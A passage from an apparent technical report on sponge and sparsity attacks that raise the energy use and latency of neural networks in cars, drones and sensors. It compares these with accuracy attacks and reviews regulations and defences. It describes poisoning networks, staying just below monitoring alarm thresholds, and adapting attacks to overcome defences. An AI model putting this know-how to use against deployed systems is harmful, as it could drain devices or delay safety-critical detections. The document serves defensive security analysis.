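| No attack | 2.8 m | The car stops 13.4 m short of her |
| Sparsity attack, report 8 ms late | 2.9 m | The car stops 13.3 m short of her |
| False objects, report 1.5 s late | 23.6 m | The car hits her at 37 km/h |
| Accuracy attack, no report at all | 30 m | The car hits her at 50 km/h |

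The detector finds the pedestrian in the first three cases. Under the sparsity attack, someone who later compared each output with its picture would find no error. The only traces would be an extra 10 centimetres of stopping distance and slightly higher energy use.

The accuracy attack does far more harm, but the attacker has to sustain it. The car needs 16.6 metres to stop, so it can still avoid the pedestrian if the system detects her within 0.97 seconds of her appearing. At 30 frames per second, the attacker has to hide her in about 29 consecutive frames.

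### Frames, ceilings and chips

Failing to detect an object in one frame rarely matters, because the tracking software keeps a record of objects already detected. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attack on a detector may have to succeed more than 98% of the time before the tracker's output changes. A pedestrian who has just appeared has less protection, because the tracker has no record of her yet.

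The extra energy from an attack adds up frame by frame, in any order. If an altered frame takes 21% more energy, altering every tenth frame raises the average by 2.1%. An attacker who wants to drain a battery therefore has to alter many frames but can choose any of them, while one who wants to cause a crash needs a short run of frames at the right moment. Poisoning the network can raise its energy use on every frame, so the attacker doesn't have to keep altering frames. Someone who poisons a network to cause errors usually has to limit them to a trigger and then put the trigger in front of the camera, because a network that was wrong on every frame would fail its first test.

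The harm from a sparsity attack is also easier to estimate in advance. The attack can remove only the savings the chip gets from skipping zeros, and an engineer can calculate that limit before the car is built. An accuracy attack can make the network miss an object it would otherwise detect. How much harm this does depends on the situation on the road, and an engineer cannot list every scene in which a missed object would be fatal.

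Moving a network to hardware with dense execution, which does not skip zero activations, stops the sparsity attack but leaves the network vulnerable to attacks on accuracy. The network computes nearly the same function on any processor, apart from differences in rounding, so an image that makes it miss a pedestrian on one chip will usually do the same on another.

### What monitors and other sensors can notice

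A monitor that checks only the output cannot detect a sparsity attack that preserves it. Gu and colleagues make this point about efficiency attacks in general and add that a monitor might detect them if it also checked timing, confidence or unusual inputs.

Leaving accuracy intact helps hide an attack, but this advantage is smaller on the road than in a laboratory. A laboratory has labelled pictures, so a fall in accuracy shows up at once. A moving car has no correct answers to compare its outputs with, and its software can only check whether they are plausible and agree with one another. Time and power are easier to check, since a clock or a current sensor can measure them directly, so an owner could in principle spot an efficiency attack without knowing whether any detection was right.

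It is hard to choose how large a slowdown should trigger an alarm. On the simulated Cnvlutin, running time varied by nearly 10% between ordinary pictures, so a 5% slowdown on one frame would not indicate an attack. An average slowdown of 5% over a week of driving would be suspicious, provided someone had recorded the normal average and the scenery had not changed.

A second sensor helps when the camera network misses a pedestrian or detects her late, provided the sensor detects her independently. The camera result was late in the Autoware simulation, where the laser scanner made the car brake at the last moment in clear weather. A second sensor does not reduce the wasted energy, however. The attack may even delay the laser scanner's results if the scanner's network has to wait for the slowed camera network on a shared processor.

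### Fallbacks, and who pays when nothing crashes

Driving software may respond to a fault by slowing down, handing control to a person or stopping. A late result can trigger these responses if the software checks for delays, but a missed pedestrian does not, because the software detects no fault. As Gu and colleagues point out, if the system made a safe stop, a delay like SlowTrack's would cause a loss of service instead of a collision.

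Some attackers may want to trigger a protective stop. The same survey describes an attack in which short, safety-sounding phrases played to a robot's microphone made it halt in up to 98.3% of attempts. This attack does not rely on extra computation, but it shows that attackers can target the fallback itself. Stopping is also not always safe, for instance in the fast lane of a motorway.

A sparsity attack on a car will usually be too weak to trigger any fallback. In that case the harm is financial, because the owner pays for the extra electricity or the manufacturer pays for a larger battery and more cooling. An accuracy attack that doesn't cause a crash can harm different people, such as passengers thrown forward when the car brakes for an object that isn't there, or the driver behind them.

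For small devices, the cost of an attack may be mostly the labour of replacing batteries. Suppose a company runs 1,000 battery-powered cameras whose batteries last five years, so it replaces 200 a year. If inference takes 30% of each camera's power and a poisoned network uses 57% more energy per picture, the batteries last about 4.3 years and the company replaces 234 a year. It would probably spend more on driving to the 34 additional cameras each year than on the extra energy.

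Gu and colleagues recommend reporting the resources an attacker uses alongside those the victim loses, and separating the one-time work of developing an attack from the work of each use. By that measure, sponge poisoning seems to take little effort, because one altered training run affects every later picture. But they warn against dismissing a resource-intensive attack where safety is at stake, because someone determined to delay a single vehicle may be willing to put in the effort.

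### When a late answer is a wrong answer

Whether a late detection is also wrong depends on how far things move during the delay. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 1 centimetre in 8 milliseconds, but 2.1 metres in 1.5 seconds, enough to take her from the kerb to the middle of a lane. If the software treats her old position as the current one, it will have her in the wrong place even though it detected her correctly in the image.

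In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) measured how much such errors can matter. Their attack, DejaVu, targets software that combines camera images with laser scans. An attacker with access to the vehicle's internal network passes off old images or scans as new ones. DejaVu delays the data without slowing the computation, so it is not an efficiency attack and does not involve lost sparsity.

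The table shows the effect on two detectors when the laser scan is one frame old and the picture is current. The scores are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects both how many real objects a detector finds and how many of its reports are right.

| Detector and driving data | Object | No delay | Laser scan one frame late |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVXNet, KITTI | Cars | 84.1 | 9.7 |
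| MVXNet, KITTI | Pedestrians | 87.6 | 34.2 |
| MVXNet, KITTI | Cyclists | 73.2 | 32.9 |
| BEVFusion, nuScenes | Cars | 88.8 | 30.5 |
| BEVFusion, nuScenes | Pedestrians | 88.1 | 57.2 |
| BEVFusion, nuScenes | Motorcycles | 75.9 | 46.6 |

In KITTI, the scanner records about ten scans per second, so a one-frame delay is roughly 0.1 seconds. In nuScenes, people labelled the objects at only two points in each second of recording, so a one-frame delay there may mean half a second.

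Part of the drop probably comes from strict scoring. Under KITTI's usual rule, a car counts as detected only if the predicted box and the true box overlap by at least 70%. For a car 4 metres long, that allows an error of about 0.7 metres along its length. An object moving at 7 metres per second relative to the scanner covers that distance in 0.1 seconds. If Shahriar and colleagues applied this rule, many of the cars counted as missed were still in the output, but slightly out of place. Such an error may be harmless for a car far ahead but matter for a cyclist passing close by.

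Delaying only the camera image did little damage. MVXNet's scores hardly changed, and BEVFusion's score for cars fell by 7.4%. Both detectors evidently rely mostly on the laser scanner, so having two sensors gave less protection than one might expect. In one example, MVXNet detected a pedestrian from an old scan although she was no longer in the current image. When both inputs were one frame late, BEVFusion's score for cars fell to 9.6.

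Tracking results followed a different pattern. A camera delay of three frames lowered the tracking accuracy for cars by 73%. Random delays of up to five frames in both sensors lowered it by 60.5%, but a steady delay of five frames in both lowered it by only 1.4%. A car acting on a view half a second old would not be safe, so this score seems to measure whether the software follows objects consistently, not whether their positions are current. An attack that slows a combined network delays the results from both sensors equally, so a tracking test might show almost no loss even if the delay were dangerous.

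Shahriar and colleagues also replayed old laser scans to Autoware in a simulator. In one run the car failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. In another it braked for a vehicle that had already passed, and in a third it lost track of its position and hit the kerb. These runs show that such failures can happen, but they do not give a crash rate. The attack requires access to the vehicle's internal network, and the researchers did not test it on a real vehicle.

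DejaVu shows that stale data can be as harmful as false data, but a sparsity attack would make data much less stale. At a relative speed of 7 metres per second, an object moves about 6 centimetres during a delay of 8 milliseconds. DejaVu also gives old data a new timestamp, whereas a slow computation keeps the original one. Software that reads the original timestamp can estimate how far a pedestrian has moved since the recording, though the estimate will be wrong if the pedestrian has stopped or turned back.

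### Other overlaps between the two kinds of attack

If a system enforces a time limit, slowing it down can also make it lose results. For example, if software discards every result more than 100 milliseconds old, a pedestrian detection that takes 103 milliseconds never reaches the planner, which then receives the same input as under an accuracy attack. Gu and colleagues report a similar effect for AESOP, an attack on systems in which the output of one model decides which others run. With limited buffers and confidence thresholds in place, the system could either process 0.006 inputs per second instead of 0.578 or discard 96.7% of its data.

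Many efficiency attacks also damage accuracy. On Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin, a computer for robots and vehicles, SlowTrack raised tracking time from 3 to 140 milliseconds and lowered the tracking accuracy score from 57 to 1. DeepSloth, which stops networks from finishing early, lowered accuracy by 75 to 99% when the attacker had white-box access. Conversely, some attacks designed to make language models misclassify text unintentionally slowed down models that can finish early. Sparsity attacks can preserve the label unusually well on the network for which the attacker crafts the picture, but they lose this property when transferred to another network without correction.

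Running time can also help an attacker who targets accuracy. If it depends on how many activations are non-zero, measuring it reveals something about the network's internals. *Timing Black-Box Attacks* (Nakai, Suzuki and Fujino, 2021) showed on a microcontroller that this information can help an attacker cause wrong answers, even when the device does not reveal its confidence scores. Hardware or software that skips zeros may therefore make a network's accuracy vulnerable as well as its efficiency. Gu and colleagues classify such a leak as a breach of confidentiality, because the attacker only has to observe the running time, not increase it.

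### Why an attacker might choose lost sparsity

One objection to treating sparsity attacks as a threat is that someone who can alter the picture from a car's camera has little reason to cause a delay of 8 milliseconds when they could hide a pedestrian instead. Both attacks use the same white-box access and much the same search.

People who consider the threat serious can give three replies. First, an attack that preserves the output may continue for months undetected by checks on the answers. Second, the attacker may have tampered with the network in the supply chain and have no access to the camera. Third, some attackers may prefer a drained device or a higher bill to a wrong answer. The second reply is not enough on its own, because someone who can poison a network to use more energy can usually also poison it to make mistakes. It needs support from one of the other replies, or from the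 practical point that the poisoned network wastes energy on every picture, while a backdoor for wrong answers works only when its trigger is present.

For cars, the objection largely holds. A crash takes a second or two, so an attacker who wants one gains little from staying hidden for months. Tampering in the supply chain achieves little if the carmaker tests the network on the real chip. Draining the battery also achieves little, since even under pessimistic assumptions a poisoned network would reduce the car's range in city traffic by 4.5%. That leaves an attacker who wants to raise the costs of a whole robotaxi fleet through a software update, but the access needed for this would also allow much worse attacks.

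A drone has a smaller battery than a car, but its rotors use most of the energy. If flying takes 150 watts and the network takes 10, a poisoned network that uses 57% more adds 5.7 watts and shortens a 30-minute flight by about one minute. That could bring down a drone returning with an almost empty battery, and the operator would probably blame wind or an old battery, so the attack's stealth is of some use to an attacker. But an attacker who wants to destroy the drone can do it faster by making it fail to detect a tree, and one who wants it to land early gains only a minute. Supply-chain tampering is more plausible than for a car if the drone's maker is small. Accuracy attacks remain the greater danger for drones that avoid obstacles by camera. For drones that only photograph fields from a safe height, a wrong label rarely causes a crash, so the two threats are closer in severity.

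The case for treating energy attacks as a separate threat is strongest for battery-powered sensors, especially cameras that spend much of their energy on recognition. A wrong answer affects one event, while an empty battery disables the device until someone visits it. The owner may check the answers occasionally but is unlikely to measure the energy of each inference. Small manufacturers are also more likely to use networks from unknown sources. An attacker who wants to get past a particular camera unseen would still prefer to cause a wrong answer at that moment, and one who can reach the camera could cover the lens. Reducing sparsity suits an attacker who wants to drain many remote devices at once, but they must all run the poisoned network on hardware that skips zeros, a condition that is hard for cheap sensors to meet.

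### What vehicle rules cover

Rules for road vehicles separate security, which concerns deliberate attacks, from safety, which concerns accidents and faults. The main security rule is the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's (UNECE) *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025). Countries that apply it approve a new vehicle type only if the manufacturer can show that it manages cyber risks.

UNECE's definitions are broad enough to include attacks that exhaust computing resources. It defines cyber security as the protection of vehicles "and their functions" from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and a threat as "a potential cause of an unwanted incident" that may harm a system, an organisation or a person. These definitions do not distinguish wrong results from late ones. Manufacturers must consider the threats listed in an annex and also "other relevant threats", so an attack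 can count even if it is not listed.

The rules apply less clearly to an attack that only wastes energy. UNECE defines risk by harm to "the organization or to an individual", which could include a fleet operator's costs, but manufacturers only need to take measures in proportion to the risk. Approval authorities also focus their tests on the risks the manufacturer rated as high. A manufacturer could reasonably rate a 1% loss of range as a low risk, and then nobody might ever test for it.

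Other duties would help if a poisoned network came from an outside supplier. Manufacturers must identify and manage supplier risks, monitor vehicles on the road, and log data that investigators can use to analyse an attack. The requirements do not specify which data to log. An investigator could not reconstruct a sparsity attack from logs that contain detections but no running times or power readings.

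ISO/SAE 21434 is the industry standard for the engineering behind these duties. According to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the regulation's requirements can be closely mapped to it. The standard treats availability, like confidentiality and integrity, as a property to protect, so a deliberate slowdown is a relevant threat even if the output stays correct.

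ISO 21448 covers the safety of functions that work as designed but are inadequate for the situation, such as a detector that fails in fog. Deliberate attacks fall under security standards instead. ISO 21448 could still apply to an unaltered scene that produces few zero activations, if the scene slowed the chip enough to delay braking.

More recent guidance, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), deals specifically with AI in series-production road vehicles and describes properties that a manufacturer can use to argue that a system is safe. It covers only dangerous vehicle behaviour caused by "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" in the AI. Failing to detect a pedestrian is clearly an output insufficiency. A correct detection that arrives too late is one only if an output must be on time to be sufficient, though a design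 that allowed too little time could also count as a systematic error. Extra energy use that never affects safety is outside the document's scope.

All of these rules concern road vehicles. The battery-powered sensors for which sparsity attacks make the most sense fall outside them, as do drones.

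## Defences and how they were tested

A defence against a sparsity attack can easily use more energy than the attack wastes. Krithivasan and colleagues say a defence should add little computation and restore the zero activations lost in the attack without reducing the network's accuracy on ordinary images.

The limit on computation is strict, because the defence runs on every picture while the attacker may alter only some. Suppose an attack multiplies the energy of an inference by E on a share p of the pictures, and the defence removes a share r of the extra energy. As a fraction of an ordinary inference's energy, the average saving per picture is

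p · r · (E − 1)

Slightly altered pictures raised energy use on the simulated Cnvlutin by about 11%. If the attacker alters one picture in ten and the defence removes half of the extra energy, the average saving is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.11, or about 0.6%. A defence that adds 1% to the energy of every inference would therefore use more than it saves. Krithivasan and colleagues left out defences that clean each picture with a second, generative network for this reason.

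### Restoring zeros in altered pictures

They tested three lighter kinds of defence against the white-box attack with unlimited changes to the picture.

Activation thresholding sets every activation below a chosen value to zero. In the example at the start of this report, the altered picture turned three zeros into 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.3 would remove all three and keep the four original activations, the smallest of which is 1.5. In a real layer, ordinary pictures also produce many small activations, and the network needs some of them. Krithivasan and colleagues started each layer's threshold at the average activation for the altered pictures, then adjusted it until sparsity rose with a tolerable loss of accuracy.

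Input smoothing tries to erase the alteration before the picture reaches the network. One version rounds each pixel value x, on a scale from 0 to 1, to k bits:

x_q = round(2ᵏ · x) / 2ᵏ

With k = 4, every value becomes a multiple of 1/16. The other version uses JPEG compression, which discards fine detail. The third defence, adversarial training, adds attacked images to the training set so that the network learns to produce as many zeros for them as for ordinary ones.

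None of these defences worked well. Thresholds that left accuracy unchanged barely weakened the attack, and even thresholds that lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 5% reduced the attack's effect on sparsity by only 6–8%. On one CIFAR-10 network, rounding to 4 bits or JPEG compression at quality 85 out of 100 reduced the effect by 5–6%, also with a 5% loss of accuracy. Adversarial training gave similar results. The paper's summary reports a slightly better result, an 8% reduction with a 4% loss of accuracy.

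The wording suggests that 8% is a share of the lost sparsity. If so, a network whose sparsity had fallen from 60% to 35% would regain only 2 of the 25 lost percentage points. Its density would fall from 65% to 63%, which would save about 3% of the work.

The test favoured the defender in one respect, because the attacker did not adapt to the defence. But Krithivasan and colleagues tested smoothing against unlimited alterations, and it is best suited to small ones, so it might do better against an attacker who has to keep the changes invisible.

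An attacker who knew the threshold could change the search to count only activations above it. This would push the values up further and might make the label harder to preserve, but nobody seems to have tried it. Gu and colleagues report that researchers tested smoothing and other simple treatments against GateDrain, an attack that makes small devices send pictures to the cloud. They tried twelve treatments, including JPEG compression, coarser pixel values and added noise. When the attacker took the treatment into account, all twelve failed and at least 99.8% of attacked pictures went to the cloud. GateDrain lowers confidence instead of removing zeros, but an attacker could adapt a sparsity attack in the same way.

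### Cutting off an expensive inference

Shumailov and colleagues proposed limiting the energy or time that one inference may use. Some software already has such limits. Gu and colleagues cite Ultralytics, which publishes widely used YOLO detectors. Its software skips the remaining pictures in a batch after a time limit.

An engineer could set the limit by measuring the network's running time on many ordinary pictures and adding a margin. If running times were normally distributed and the limit were three standard deviations above the average, about 0.13% of ordinary frames would exceed it. At 30 frames per second, that is about 146 lost frames an hour without any attack. A higher limit loses fewer frames but lets an attacker raise energy use further without exceeding it. If someone has already poisoned the network, the measurements will include the effect of the attack, and the limit will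 be higher as a result.

Cut-offs suit language models better than image classifiers. If a sponge example would use 30 times the normal energy, stopping at twice the normal amount saves most of that energy. A sparsity attack raises energy use much less. In the example of VGG16 on Cnvlutin, an altered frame takes 28 milliseconds instead of 20. A limit of 24 milliseconds would save 4 milliseconds but discard an answer that was almost ready and probably correct.

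A car can usually cope with one lost frame. But if an attack pushes every frame over the limit, the cut-off stops the camera network from returning any results, and the car has to rely on other sensors, slow down or stop, even though it could have tolerated the slower processing. It would be better to keep the last complete result and run a smaller network that can finish in the remaining time even under dense execution.

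A cut-off makes more sense for a battery-powered camera, where losing an answer matters less. But an intruder could exploit the cut-off by making the camera's network exceed the limit at the right moment, so that the camera reports nothing.

### Monitoring zeros and power

In their survey, Gu and colleagues describe monitoring activation sparsity as a lightweight way to warn of attacks on any architecture, and cite Müller and Quiring for it. Müller and Quiring show that sponge examples raise activation density, which a monitor could look for, but they do not test a monitor. Published detection rates for one are hard to find. Gu and colleagues therefore seem too generous in classifying this defence as directly evaluated.

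The published densities suggest that a monitor could catch careless attackers. On all seven of Müller and Quiring's networks, flat images had a higher average density than the 100 densest of 50,000 ordinary photographs. An alarm set at the average density of those 100 would go off for fewer than 0.2% of the photographs and probably for most flat images. The attack by Krithivasan and colleagues might also stand out. On one of their networks, even small changes to the input reduced sparsity, on average, by more than sparsity varied between ordinary pictures.

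A careful attacker would stay just below the alarm threshold, which on ResNet-18 would still allow about 15% more work. A camera pointed at a flat scene could also set off false alarms for hours. Averaging over a longer period would not prevent these false alarms, but it would make a small, lasting increase easier to notice.

Counting zeros should add little overhead on a chip that already detects them to skip them, provided the chip makes the count available to software. A power sensor works without access to the network's internal values, but its readings also change with temperature, clock speed and the device's other activity.

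A poisoned network is harder to judge without a clean copy to compare it with. Te Lintelo and colleagues expect that sponge poisoning would be easy to spot and SkipSponge would not, but they did not build a detector. They also say that only SkipSponge lets the attacker cap the extra energy to avoid detection, but Cinà and colleagues had already shown that an attacker can do this with sponge poisoning by lowering λ, the weight given to non-zero activations.

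Krithivasan and colleagues point out that an alarm does not reduce the extra energy use the attack causes. Someone still has to block the source of the pictures or repair the network.

### Repairing a poisoned network

Cinà and colleagues tried to repair poisoned networks by training them further with the sign of λ reversed, which penalised non-zero activations instead of rewarding them. The table gives energy ratios from the simulator, where 1 means that skipping zeros saves no energy.

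| Pictures and network | Clean | Poisoned | Repaired | Accuracy, poisoned → repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.749 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 90.9% → 90.4% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.689 | 0.894 | 0.713 | 87.9% → 85.5% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 0.767 | 0.967 | 0.858 | 92.9% → 92.7% |
| Traffic signs, VGG16 | 0.708 | 0.956 | 0.912 | 93.2% → 90.3% |
| Faces, ResNet-18 | 0.673 | 0.978 | 0.564 | 78.1% → 78.0% |
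| Faces, VGG16 | 0.627 | 0.984 | 0.555 | 79.7% → 78.7% |

The repair removed about 88% of the extra energy on CIFAR-10, but only 55% and 18% on traffic signs. On faces, the repaired networks used 11–16% less energy than the clean ones. The same training could therefore make an untampered network more efficient. It would also leave more zero activations for a later attack to remove, although the network could not use more energy than it would if it ran without skipping zeros.

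The main drawback is the amount of additional training needed. Cinà and colleagues found that a short repair left the network with higher energy use or lower accuracy than a clean one, while a full repair took as much training as a new network. They conclude that it is cheaper to discard the poisoned network. This advice is little help to a customer who outsourced the training because they could not afford it, but a large carmaker could probably pay for a replacement.

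### Cheaper repairs and SkipSponge

Te Lintelo and colleagues tested repairs that need less computation. Each is made once, after training, so it adds no computation to later inferences. A defender can add random noise to a network's parameters, clip the extreme values, or set some parameters to zero and retrain briefly (fine-pruning). The researchers strengthened each change until accuracy fell by 5%. The retraining in fine-pruning took 5% as many passes through the data as the original training.

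Defenders usually apply noise and clipping to the convolution weights, but SkipSponge changes the biases. Te Lintelo and colleagues therefore also tested applying noise and clipping to the biases. This assumes that the defender knows how the attack works. The table shows how much extra energy use remained after four of the defences.

| Attack, pictures and network | No defence | Noise on weights | Noise on biases | Clipped biases | Fine-pruned biases |
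|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkipSponge, CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 4.0% | 4.1% | 0.4% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| SkipSponge, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 3.0% | 2.9% | 0.8% | −0.1% | 0.8% |
| SkipSponge, traffic signs, VGG16 | 6.5% | 6.7% | 3.9% | 6.1% | 4.9% |
| SkipSponge, traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 3.6% | 3.5% | 2.0% | −1.3% | 3.8% |
| Sponge poisoning, CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 32.6% | 32.4% | 32.3% | 32.3% | 31.6% |
| Sponge poisoning, traffic signs, VGG16 | 25.8% | 25.8% | 25.4% | 25.9% | 25.8% |

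Adding noise to the weights had almost no effect. The defences that target biases removed part or all of SkipSponge's effect in most of these cases. They hardly affected sponge poisoning, which changes parameters throughout the network. In the last row, fine-pruning also reduced accuracy from 74% to 51%.

Fine-pruning can make SkipSponge harder to notice, because an owner who checked only accuracy would think the repair had succeeded. On traffic signs, it brought ResNet-18's accuracy back from 88% to 93%, the level before the attack, but the increase in energy use stayed at nearly 4%.

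Te Lintelo and colleagues also retrained networks with a penalty on large parameters. A strong enough penalty could reverse the energy increase, but accuracy fell whenever the attack became less effective.

### Pruning on wearable sensors

Ordinary pruning, which removes weights that matter little, can also reduce the harm. Hasan, Zangoti and Anagnostopoulos (2025), in *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI*, applied sponge poisoning to models for wearable sensors and found that pruning made them much more resistant. According to a survey by Gu and colleagues, pruning reduced the energy overhead from about 4 times to about 1.3 times but also lowered accuracy, though they do not report by how much.

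A fourfold increase is far larger than any found in the tests on image classifiers. If lost activation sparsity alone caused it, skipping zeros must have been saving at least three quarters of the energy before the attack. That is possible for a small sensor model with very few active neurons, but the fourfold figure should not be applied to a car's camera network.

It is also not obvious why pruning should help so much. If a chip skips both zero weights and zero activations, and pruning removes a share w of the weights evenly, the work is proportional to

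d · (1 − w)

where d is the activation density. Pruning then reduces the work of the clean and the poisoned model by the same factor, so the attack still multiplies the energy by four. The overhead falls to 1.3 only in comparison with the original, unpruned model, and only if pruning removes about two thirds of the weights (4 × 0.325 = 1.3). Pruning that removes whole neurons could have a different effect, because it also removes their activations. In either case, a pruned model uses less energy under attack, but the attacker may still be able to remove most of the saving from zero activations.

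### Limits on false objects

Defences against attacks that flood a system with false objects have produced more impressive results. TrackShield, which Gu and colleagues describe in their survey, limits how many detections and stored objects enter each stage of matching during tracking. It sets these limits at the 99th percentile of the counts in ordinary driving. Two further rules restrict new objects and remove likely false ones when the counts look abnormal.

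On a Jetson AGX Orin under the SlowTrack attack, TrackShield reduced tracking time from 140 to 6.3 milliseconds. The share of frames that missed a 50-millisecond deadline fell from 100% to 0.7%. TrackShield itself added about 1 millisecond per frame. The limits alone reduced tracking time to 12.6 milliseconds. TrackShield did not restore tracking accuracy, and its developers did not test it against an attacker who adapted to it.

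A limit on the number of boxes entering non-maximum suppression restricts the work in that step, but a limit on the number leaving it usually comes too late to do so. Gu and colleagues describe a test that reduced the output from at least 152 boxes to at most 8, but this does not show that non-maximum suppression became faster.

Another defence is to train the detector to produce fewer false objects. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Can’t Slow Me Down*, noticed that false objects appear mainly in the background, so they altered the background of training pictures and taught the detector to ignore the changes. They continued training until the average number of boxes was low enough for the target device. This training raised the detector's speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second on a Jetson Orin NX.

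The speed tests used everyday photographs, on which the defence lowered YOLOv5s's mean average precision without an attack by only 4.4 points (from 73.3 to 68.9). On driving pictures, the drop was 16.1 points (from 50.7 to 34.6). Tianyi Wang and colleagues tested their defence against three existing attacks, but not against an attack designed to overcome it. Some pictures may also still produce many boxes even when the average number is low.

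This kind of training may work better on false objects than on lost zeros because a false object is an error, which training for accuracy already discourages. A small extra activation that leaves the label unchanged is not an error, so training has to discourage it separately, which risks discouraging activations that the network needs.

### Why dense execution is the natural limit

TrackShield caps work that could otherwise grow very large. A sparsity attack cannot raise the work above that of dense execution, so the sure remedy is to provide enough time and power for dense execution.

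A lower limit would have to discard non-zero activations, which the network uses to compute its answer. The closest equivalent to TrackShield is a network that always keeps the same share of its activations, such as the largest half. Choosing the largest values also takes computation, and none of the experiments described here tested this design against a sparsity attack.

Engineers should measure the worst case on the actual chip with all activations non-zero, instead of copying the figure for an ordinary dense chip. A chip that skips zeros can use slightly more energy than a dense one when there are no zeros to skip. Suppose it stores each non-zero activation in 8 bits and adds 1 bit to every position to mark whether it is zero. With no zeros, it moves 9 bits per activation, 12.5% more than the 8 bits a dense chip moves. Gu and colleagues add that even a fixed number of operations does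 not guarantee a fixed running time, because memory access and other programs can cause delays.

Provisioning for worst-case energy use is least attractive for spiking networks. In their worst case, every neuron fires at every time step, and designing for that would remove most of the reason for using them.

### Ranking the defences

The table ranks the defences against sparsity attacks by how firmly they limit energy use. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and changes the attack to overcome it.

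| Defence | Effect on cost | Main drawback | Tested against an adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisioning for dense execution | Bounds the number of operations | Faster chip or smaller network | Not needed, because the bound holds for every input |
| Cut-off for energy or time | Bounds the cost of one inference | Loses the answer | Partly: poisoning can stay below an energy limit |
| Further training | Lowers the average | Can cost as much as new training | No |
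| Pruning | Lowers the average | Some loss of accuracy | No |
| Repairs aimed at biases | Lower the average for SkipSponge | Little effect on sponge poisoning | No |
| Thresholding, smoothing and adversarial training | Lower the average slightly | 4–5% loss of accuracy | No |
| Monitoring of sparsity or power | Raises an alarm | False alarms | No |

Gu and colleagues write that none of the defences in their survey had been tested against an adaptive latency attacker, but their own description of the GateDrain test contradicts this. For sparsity attacks, the closest equivalent is the experiment in which Cinà and colleagues lowered λ. Even then, an energy limit would still have forced the attacker to accept a smaller increase in energy use.
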